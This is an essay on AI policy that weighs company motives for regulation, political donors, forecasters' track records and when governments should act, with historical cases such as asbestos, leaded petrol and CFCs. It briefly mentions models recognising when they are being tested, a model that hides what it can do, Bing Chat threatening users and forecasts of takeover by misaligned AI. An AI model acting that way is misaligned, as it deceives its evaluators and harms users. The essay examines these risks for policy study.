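Leading companies spent much of 2026 asking governments to regulate them. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Both accepted that outside evaluators should have continuing access to their companies, much as employees do (Carson, 2026, *The people building the most powerful AI*). Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads one of Public First's super PACs, called this "meaningful progress" but wanted binding rules.

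The simplest explanation is that company leaders believe their own warnings. If they do, we would expect them to support rules that would cost their companies money, and to ask for the same things in private as in public. OpenAI's costly pause in September is some evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence, because the company already did most of what the law requires. The leaked draft is evidence against Anthropic's sincerity, because the company asked for less in it than Amodei's public warnings seem to justify.

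Companies might instead want a weak federal rule that overrides state laws. A company with this aim would fight state bills even without a federal law to replace them, and would reject a federal floor. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores fits this explanation well. Brockman, together with Anna Brockman, has given the network at least $25 million, but in November he also signed OpenAI's call for common limits on AI capability. These positions are compatible, because someone can want strict national limits and still oppose a patchwork of state laws. If the network also wants such limits, we would expect it to support candidates who would vote for them.

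A third possibility is that large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but only 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion. This explanation doesn't fit the existing state laws well, because they place their heaviest duties on the largest developers. It would be more convincing if the leading developers lobbied for a much lower threshold, or for a licence that took years to obtain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage rather than seeking new barriers. It also warns that doctors, lawyers and other professions could capture an AI regulator to protect their jobs.

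A company can have all three motives at once, and one that sincerely warns about AI risk may still propose a law that serves its own interests. The specific terms it asks for are therefore more informative than whether it says it wants regulation. If a leading developer backed a federal law that let an independent regulator block its models, and accepted that states could set stricter rules, that would be strong evidence of sincerity.

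### Money on the safety side

Safety advocates also depend on concentrated money. By late June, pro-safety super PACs had outspent groups that favour lighter rules, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that was not true of election spending.

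Anthropic employees gave Public First's super PACs more than $2 million, in addition to $1 million from Amodei. Donors with shares in the company could profit from rules that favor it. Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not be used on elections, but paying for a group's other work leaves the group more money for campaigns.

This criticism predates the super PACs. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows to work in congressional offices. Critics said the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative dangers and towards rules that favoured the leading companies. The organisation that placed the fellows denied directing their work.

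Olson's theory suggests why the safety side relies on rich donors. Millions of people who would each benefit slightly from a campaign will not pay for it, so someone rich with strong beliefs has to. Such a donor may represent the public's interest, or only their own idea of it, and the public has no way to dismiss them. If voters knew who the donors were, they could at least take the donors' interests into account. But neither Public First Action, which has said it raised $80 million, nor Build American AI, the non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, has to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing money to super PACs, which do have to name their donors.

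## Commentators: influence without a record of being right

Commentators can influence officials without reporting anything, whereas lobbyists have to report what their clients pay them. Nobody keeps count of how often commentators are right.

Few officials have time to read technical papers on AI, so they rely on columnists, podcasters, academics and activists who explain the subject in public. Some investors have more than one kind of influence. Marc Andreessen, who made the "Sputnik" remark about DeepSeek, also helps fund Leading the Future, and David Sacks hosted a podcast before advising President Trump.

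Officials have no simple way to tell which of these people are experts. Gelman, a statistician, noticed the same problem in disaster policy in *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*. Doctors and retired officers have a recognised route to being experts on medicine and defence, but he could think of none for disasters, and suspected that media-friendly academics filled the gap. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg replied that emergency management is a profession with its own journals, training certificates and about 12,000 jobs. A reader added that Gelman had forgotten civil engineers. Gelman agreed that he had, even though one of his closest colleagues is a civil engineer, and thought this supported his point about who gets asked.

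### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research found that accountability improves judgment only under narrow conditions, began testing political experts in the 1980s. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms surprised both sides, their advisers explained away their wrong predictions and learned little.

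Tetlock reports in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that 284 experts made 28,000 predictions for the study between 1984 and 2003. They included officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each expert divided 10 points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

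Tetlock then scored forecasters on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures whether they give higher odds to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days, and forecasts a 30% chance every day, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

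The experts in Philip Tetlock's study were barely more accurate than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and less accurate than a simple rule that assumed recent trends would continue. When they were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton). They did no better in their own fields than outside them. Undergraduates did far worse, though, so the study doesn't justify preferring the opinions of people who know nothing about the subject.

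The experts with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock's explanation starts with how experts think. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many and see the case for the other side. Foxes forecast better, but a television producer choosing between someone who is certain of a coup in Saudi Arabia and someone who thinks the status quo will probably continue will invite the first. Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs* reproduces a passage from the book that puts the correlation between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight at 0.28. That accounts for about 8% of the variation, so fame is only a weak reason to distrust a particular expert.

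Experts who were wrong excused themselves by saying they had nearly been right, had erred on the safe side, or needed more time. Collins notes that almost none of them accepted "nearly right" as an excuse from rivals, and that hedgehogs still did worse after Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defences. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the questions were unusually hard, so experts couldn't show how much they knew about easier ones. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why they did worse than a trend line on the same questions.

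### How the Brier score works

The Brier score, named after an American meteorologist, reduces a forecast to one number. Write the forecast as a probability f, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is:

(f − o)²

Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up both outcomes, which doubles the figures.)

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
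|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "It could happen" | None | None |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, which scores 0.49. The most confident gave her 95% or 98%, which score 0.90 and 0.96. One election is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but over a few hundred questions such differences separate good forecasters from bad ones.

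The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a columnist thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening. Publishing 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. Publishing 90% gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. Exaggerating therefore makes the columnist's score worse, though it may bring more readers.

"Could happen" is compatible with a chance of 1% or 99%. A commentator who uses the phrase can claim to have warned everyone if the event happens, and can deny having predicted it if it doesn't. Much writing about AI, on every side, is this vague. For example, neither "AI could end humanity" nor "AI may turn out to be a normal technology" can be scored for accuracy.

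### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to estimate existential risks. Some were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well on short-term questions in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI as 3% and the superforecasters' as 0.38%.

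Participants argued with one another for months and could earn money for being persuasive, yet few changed their minds. But both groups made AI a priority for extra resources. An official considering whether to spend more on AI safety could have acted on that agreement without deciding whose percentage was right.

There are reasons to doubt the percentages themselves. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the specialists dropped out. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Specialists who have thought about the question for years are probably less easily swayed by its wording, but the tournament did not test this.

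By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the chance each group had given to what AI actually achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI models.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
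| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But neither group was pessimistic about all technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

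Forecasters continue to be surprised. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median specialist answered 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The same specialists thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. They defined this as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work for a reasonable price. Their median date for that agreement, if it happened, was 2050.

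### Why being right about progress does not settle the argument

The tournament's results do not support the conclusion that the specialists were right about AI progress and are therefore right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the participants with the best scores were no more or less worried about catastrophe than those with the worst. The most and least worried participants also made similar forecasts for the near future, so near-term results could not have clearly shown whose judgment was better.

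A forecast of AI catastrophe combines at least two estimates, the probability that very powerful AI arrives and the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic puts the first at 10% and the second at 1%, a total risk of 0.1%. A worried colleague puts them at 60% and one-third, a total of 20%. Rapid progress then persuades both that powerful AI is 90% likely. The sceptic's total rises to 0.9% and the colleague's to 30%. The sceptic has admitted a large error and raised the total ninefold, but the two still disagree by a factor of more than 30.

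Disagreements about AI risk can be very large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people from opposite camps. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI when they assumed that general intelligence would arrive by 2070, but the estimate was still only a percent or two.

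Forecasters with good records also disagree about AI risk. Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 2.13%. The questions differ, since a takeover need not kill that many people, but that probably doesn't explain all of the twelvefold gap.

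The Brier score also cannot test forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 0.38% will score better than a forecast of 3%, and if it does not, nobody will be there to calculate the scores. Forecasts of smaller catastrophes can be scored whether or not the event happens, but such events are rare enough that it could take decades to tell a 1% yearly risk from a 0.1% one.

### Changing one's mind in public

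Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on which many of the field's leading figures appear, was "moderately bearish in the short term" about AI in December 2025, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. But eleven months after the first essay, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. His main reasons for the change were AI's success in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, and signs that AI was already speeding up AI research.

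Other commentators changed their views in the same direction that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces many of these changes to a report by METR, an independent evaluator that had spent three months inside Anthropic. When several people revise their views after reading the same report, an official should not count each of them as separate evidence.

Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are "updating too quickly" (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*). METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. Many people who expect a long wait for superintelligence already accept that this automation may come soon. They think the next step, to AI that beats experts at everything, will stall for lack of data from other fields. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, so this too was a public change of mind.

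Changing one's mind is generally a good sign in a forecaster. When events surprised Tetlock's experts, foxes moved their probabilities 59% as far as the evidence required, and hedgehogs only 19%. But a reader cannot tell from one reversal whether a commentator is following the evidence or the crowd. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day. Patel replied that he used AI every day but that whether he had a real job was "debatable", though a list of dated predictions would have been a better answer.

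Patel's guests have begun to supply such predictions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave about 20%. If Kokotajlo's figure were 60%, his Brier score would be 0.36 and Erdil's 0.04 if this did not happen, and 0.16 and 0.64 if it did (lower is better). Erdil also expected that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed, both of which anyone can check.

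### When warnings do not come true

People who warn about AI should have to meet the same standard. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that safety advocates used up some of their credibility too early. After ChatGPT's release they pushed for rules on dangers that did not yet exist, and needed vivid scenarios to justify those rules. Advocates usually hedged carefully, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press reports. Some officials came away with an exaggerated idea of how soon AI would help terrorists make pathogens. Tests then found little such danger from the models of the time, and the advocates who had relied on this example lost credibility.

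Later evidence about biology is mixed. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 skilled forecasters. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

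Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, the opposite of their error about its test performance. In a trial by the non-profit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others could also use the AI models of mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Virologists were the least accurate, with a forecast of 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, with 16%. The trial cannot rule out a benefit from later models, but it suggests that the officials Leicht describes were alarmed too early.

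A more worried group of forecasters did better. The 421 respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly early in their careers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something like extinction. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on a test of AI research tasks and on one of very hard mathematics. They expected three leading developers to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. People who worry about AI thus seem to forecast its progress fairly well but overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

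When a disaster doesn't happen, how much credibility an adviser who warned of it should lose depends on the probability the adviser gave. Suppose an official starts out 50% confident that the adviser is right about the yearly risk, and otherwise thinks there is no risk. If the adviser said 20% a year, three quiet years should lower that confidence to 34%. If the adviser said 2% a year, it should fall only to 48%. An adviser who gave no number can't point to one if the official later remembers the warning as a prediction that the disaster would happen.

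Describing scenarios in detail can make people overestimate how likely they are. Tetlock asked experts for the chance that Quebec would leave Canada, then split the possible futures into many detailed stories and asked about each. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 158%, and reached 209% among foxes, the experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory. For the same reason, a detailed story of an AI takeover can make one seem likelier than it is, and a list of twelve ways in which everything might turn out well can do the same for a good outcome.

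Leicht argues that advocates should have used their early influence to support AI safety institutes, which had few opponents, and waited to pursue binding rules until the dangers were easier to see. He concedes that this works only if the danger grows gradually enough to give warning. The American institute's later upheavals suggest that building institutions first was riskier than it looked in 2024.

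In 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described how warnings about AI can sound to an official. He imagines a senior policymaker whose morning already includes a land war in Europe, the threat of inflation, rising tension with China and classified reports of planned attacks. An earnest young researcher then announces that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the policymaker deals with it first. Clark writes that people who believe this often don't realise how crazy they sound.

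If the policymaker acts anyway, successful prevention earns little credit, as with levees, and even the researcher comes back to say that the new rules were the bare minimum and that the problem has grown. Clark did not mean this as an excuse for officials. But Clark is an executive of a company racing to build the technology, and so is hardly a neutral source on why governments do so little about it. The account does fit Leicht's complaint about short meetings, because an adviser who has ten minutes to explain a 5% risk will be tempted to leave out the probability.

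### Does commentary change policy?

Errors by commentators matter less if officials ignore commentators. One researcher compared worldwide news coverage of AI and nuclear energy over more than a decade with Google searches and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. The volume of press coverage did not help predict regulation once the researcher accounted for how often people searched for a technology. Public interest seemed to lead press coverage, since searches predicted more positive coverage but not the reverse.

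Alarm did not seem necessary to prompt regulators either. AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month to 1 a month after ChatGPT's release, while coverage of AI was more favourable than in any other long period in the data. The product's popularity may have attracted regulators more than warnings did.

These findings are only weak evidence that commentary has no influence. The statistical tests could not establish whether public attention causes regulation or whether new products drive attention, coverage and regulation together. The count of regulatory events gives a minor guideline the same weight as a major statute. The volume of coverage is also a poor measure of commentary's influence, because a column that persuades a committee chair counts as one article among hundreds of thousands.

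Experiments find larger effects. In 2017 Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White reported an experiment in which dozens of mostly small American news outlets published stories on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks. Social media discussion of those subjects clearly increased. A year later Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found that reading one newspaper opinion piece shifted the views of both ordinary readers and policy professionals, and that part of the shift lasted at least a month. Neither experiment tested whether these effects led to legislation. Together they suggest that commentators can change what people think about an issue, while events and products have more influence on when governments take it up.

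### Keeping score

In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock proposed monitoring pundits systematically, as other professions are monitored. Some evidence suggests this would change their behaviour. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a public forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock, who co-led the winning team, thinks being scored made even opinionated hedgehogs more careful. Brief training in probability also improved accuracy.

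Commentators who benefit from being vague will not volunteer to have their predictions scored. But a congressional committee could ask every witness on AI for probabilities on the same dated questions, and publish the scores once the answers were known. The questions would have to be about events within a year or two, such as whether an AI system will cause $1 billion of damage or whether a developer will report losing control of a model. The committee should also score a simple rule that predicts no change, because individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat such a rule. It would also need patience, because even 38 questions did not reveal a reliable difference between specialists and superforecasters.

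Commentators' forecasts may soon be compared with those of AI models, which would be a tougher standard. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that few of the questions have resolved and that those few skew towards the shortest time horizons. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the comparison. An editor could still check a model's forecast before printing a columnist's, though it would be unwise to rely on a developer's own model for forecasts about the dangers of AI.

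Scores would also protect officials. Tetlock describes how intelligence agencies get blamed for missing an attack, become jumpy, and then get blamed for false alarms. An official who acted on a 10% forecast from someone with a good public record could show that record to a hostile committee if the danger never appeared.

Disclosure of interests is easier to arrange. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) tells the audience that Christiano, a safety researcher, had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano said that without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He urged AI companies to pause some of their research. Listeners who know about the board seat can consider both that such a pause would be costly to OpenAI and that the warning makes the company's technology sound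 very powerful.

Disclosure can backfire, however. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more exaggerated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. A listener who knows only that an adviser has a motive to exaggerate cannot tell how much the adviser is exaggerating, but may be able to estimate it from a record of the adviser's past forecasts.

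## How much proof to demand before acting

Officials who cannot tell which forecasters to trust often ask for more evidence before they regulate AI. Choosing to wait makes them less likely to stop something safe but more likely to allow something harmful, so whether waiting is right depends on the case.

There are good reasons to wait. People learn about a technology by using it, so later rules can deal with problems that have appeared. Early rules may focus on the wrong things. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, for example, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Rules are also hard to undo. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that people do not react the same way (Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*), but the labels stayed until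 2000.

### What waiting costs

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will do 1,000 units of harm unless the government acts first. Acting costs 20 units and prevents all of the harm.

A government that acts now pays 20 whatever the truth is. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the danger is real, it either learns this in time and pays 20, or learns too late and suffers the full 1,000. With a 20% chance that the harm arrives before the truth is known, the expected cost of waiting is:

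0.05 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 10.8

Waiting is therefore better. But if the chance that the harm arrives first is 50%, the expected loss from waiting is 25.5, so acting now is better. The two options are equal when that chance is about 39%.

Two officials can agree on how likely and how serious a danger is and still disagree about whether to act, because one expects more warning than the other. Waiting for small accidents is reasonable for someone who thinks AI will cause them before large ones, but not for someone who expects a sudden jump in ability or a model that hides what it can do.

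The example assumes that an early rule works. If it might fail, acting early beats waiting at the 50% figure only if the rule has at least a 78% chance of working. This argues strongly for delay when nobody knows how to write the rule. But if the government can repeal the rule and save half of its cost when the danger proves imaginary, acting now costs 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 10, or 10.5, which is slightly less than waiting costs even at the 20% figure. Legislators should therefore need less proof to pass a rule that expires unless they renew it.

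In this example, acting now is never worthwhile if the danger has less than a 2% chance of being real, because 2% of 1,000 is only 20. The threshold falls as the harm grows relative to the cost of preventing it. According to the National Academies, Talbot Page similarly argued in 1978 that a "reasonable doubt" about a toxic chemical's safety may justify action when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit. But the National Academies also note that this kind of caution assumes, among other things, that it takes no significant resources from other problems and that removing one hazard does not create another. A rule that delayed a model useful for medical research, for example, could lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

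### Two dilemmas

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which engines and refineries had come to rely on.

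In the calculation, this makes acting late cost more than acting early. With a 20% chance that the harm arrives first, late action would have to cost 250, more than twelve times as much as early action, for acting now to become the better choice. Such an increase is plausible for some decisions about AI. For example, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and do little damage if they turn out to be wrong.

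Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare. AI abilities grow quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. By design, the report recommends no policy.

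Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. This is a reason to doubt that waiting for more evidence will settle the question. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Active Site trial later found that models from that year gave novices little help in the laboratory. Some of this caution may therefore have been unnecessary, but a company can loosen a safeguard when better evidence arrives.

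### Can a guess justify a law?

The calculation needs a probability, and two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that nobody has a usable one for extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic to accept an estimate. Car insurers can point to past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk from a large one, but forecasters have no comparable theory of AI, so they are left with personal judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk at 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave.

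Narayanan and Kapoor also show why a good record on other questions does not help. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a figure below 1%, and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Detecting this habit reliably with the Brier score would take roughly a trillion forecasts, because the exaggeration adds so little to the average error.

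Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that people can reasonably reject one that rests on a guess. They still want governments to respond faster to new evidence and to adopt policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions must make the case for them. That is a reasonable principle about freedom, but it does not make waiting safer, because a government that refuses to estimate a risk ends up treating it as small.

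The disagreement among forecasters matters most when a rule is expensive. In the example, acting costs 20 and is never worthwhile if the risk is below 2%. The tournament's median superforecaster, who put the risk at 0.38%, would always wait. The median specialist, who put it at 3%, would act if the harm had more than a 66% chance of arriving before the truth was known. If acting cost only 1, the superforecaster would act if that chance was above 26%, and the specialist if it was above about 3%, so both would support a low-cost rule if the harm was likely to arrive first.

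### Who controls the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenge Narayanan, Kapoor and others who want strong evidence before governments make costly commitments. They argue that a high standard of proof favours whoever controls the evidence, which in AI is mostly companies. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid looking for danger, because lawyers advise them not to record risks in documents that a court might later read.

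Evidence can also be reassuring right up until a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues think those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings.

A doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a physicist arguing against climate action in 1990 and members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047 in a 2024 letter all asked for more evidence, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed that bill. The resemblance proves little about their sincerity, because an honest sceptic would use the same words. Tobacco companies were dishonest because they asked for proof while hiding what they knew. A better test of an AI company's sincerity is whether it helps outsiders collect the evidence it asks for.

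Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a list of ingredients is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce information. Their fifteen proposals include registering models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of the fifteen, a government AI safety institute. State laws have since added others, such as incident reports in California.

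The calculation supports this approach if the information arrives in time. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 unit and reduces the chance of being caught unprepared from 50% to 20%. The total cost is 1 + 10.8, or 11.8, compared with 20 for acting now and 25.5 for waiting without the rule. But the saving disappears if nobody reads the reports or those who read them lack the power to act. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model negligible, which is fair for a short form but not for an independent assessment that takes months.

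The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Casper, Kapoor and Narayanan all contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Process rules can also be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction is tiny. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a government may restrict development before it has the evidence.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

British factory inspectors warned about asbestos dust in 1898. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931, after a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. It did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses in 1989 after ten years of work. A federal court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome rules would not be enough. In 2024, the agency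 banned the last type still in use.

Asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, so by the time the evidence was conclusive, millions of workers had already breathed the dust. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, hundreds of thousands of people have died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. A ban in the 1990s came too late to protect workers exposed in the 1950s.

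Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in February 1923, four months after a chemistry professor had warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". Workers at all three plants that made the lead additive then developed psychosis, and several died, as Needleman (1997) describes in *Clamped in a Straitjacket*. Production stopped for a time, and the Public Health Service called a meeting of experts in 1925. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research.

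The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. Its spokesman, Robert Kehoe, argued that some lead in the body was natural and that critics had to prove harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people were carrying far more lead than their ancestors had. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, points out that removing lead from petrol took sixty years, compared with two to introduce it. Leaded petrol had largely left the American market by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*.

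This case fits Casper and colleagues' argument well. The government decided to wait for evidence but left the job of producing it to companies that would lose money if they found harm. Health evidence helped end the delay, but so did catalytic converters. American carmakers began fitting them in 1975 to reduce other pollution, and lead ruined the converters.

### The ozone layer and the year 2000

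Governments acted faster against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, before scientists had firmly established what caused the hole. Slides from CHE (2013), a health and environment group, give a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

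The manufacturers' interests had also changed. DuPont, the largest, at first disputed the science, but it began supporting international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. DuPont was developing substitutes that cost several times as much, and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. It also expected the United States to restrict CFCs, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. An AI developer with better safeguards than its rivals might similarly gain from a rule that required them, though nobody yet sells a safe substitute for the most powerful models.

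The Montreal Protocol also shows how to act before the evidence is complete. It first required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and scheduled regular scientific reviews. As the evidence grew stronger, governments replaced this target with a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. If the original theory had been wrong, they could have relaxed the limits.

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people concluded the warnings had been exaggerated. A book review by Bayesian Investor (2018) lists Y2K among "failed warnings", alongside predictions of mass famine in the 1970s.

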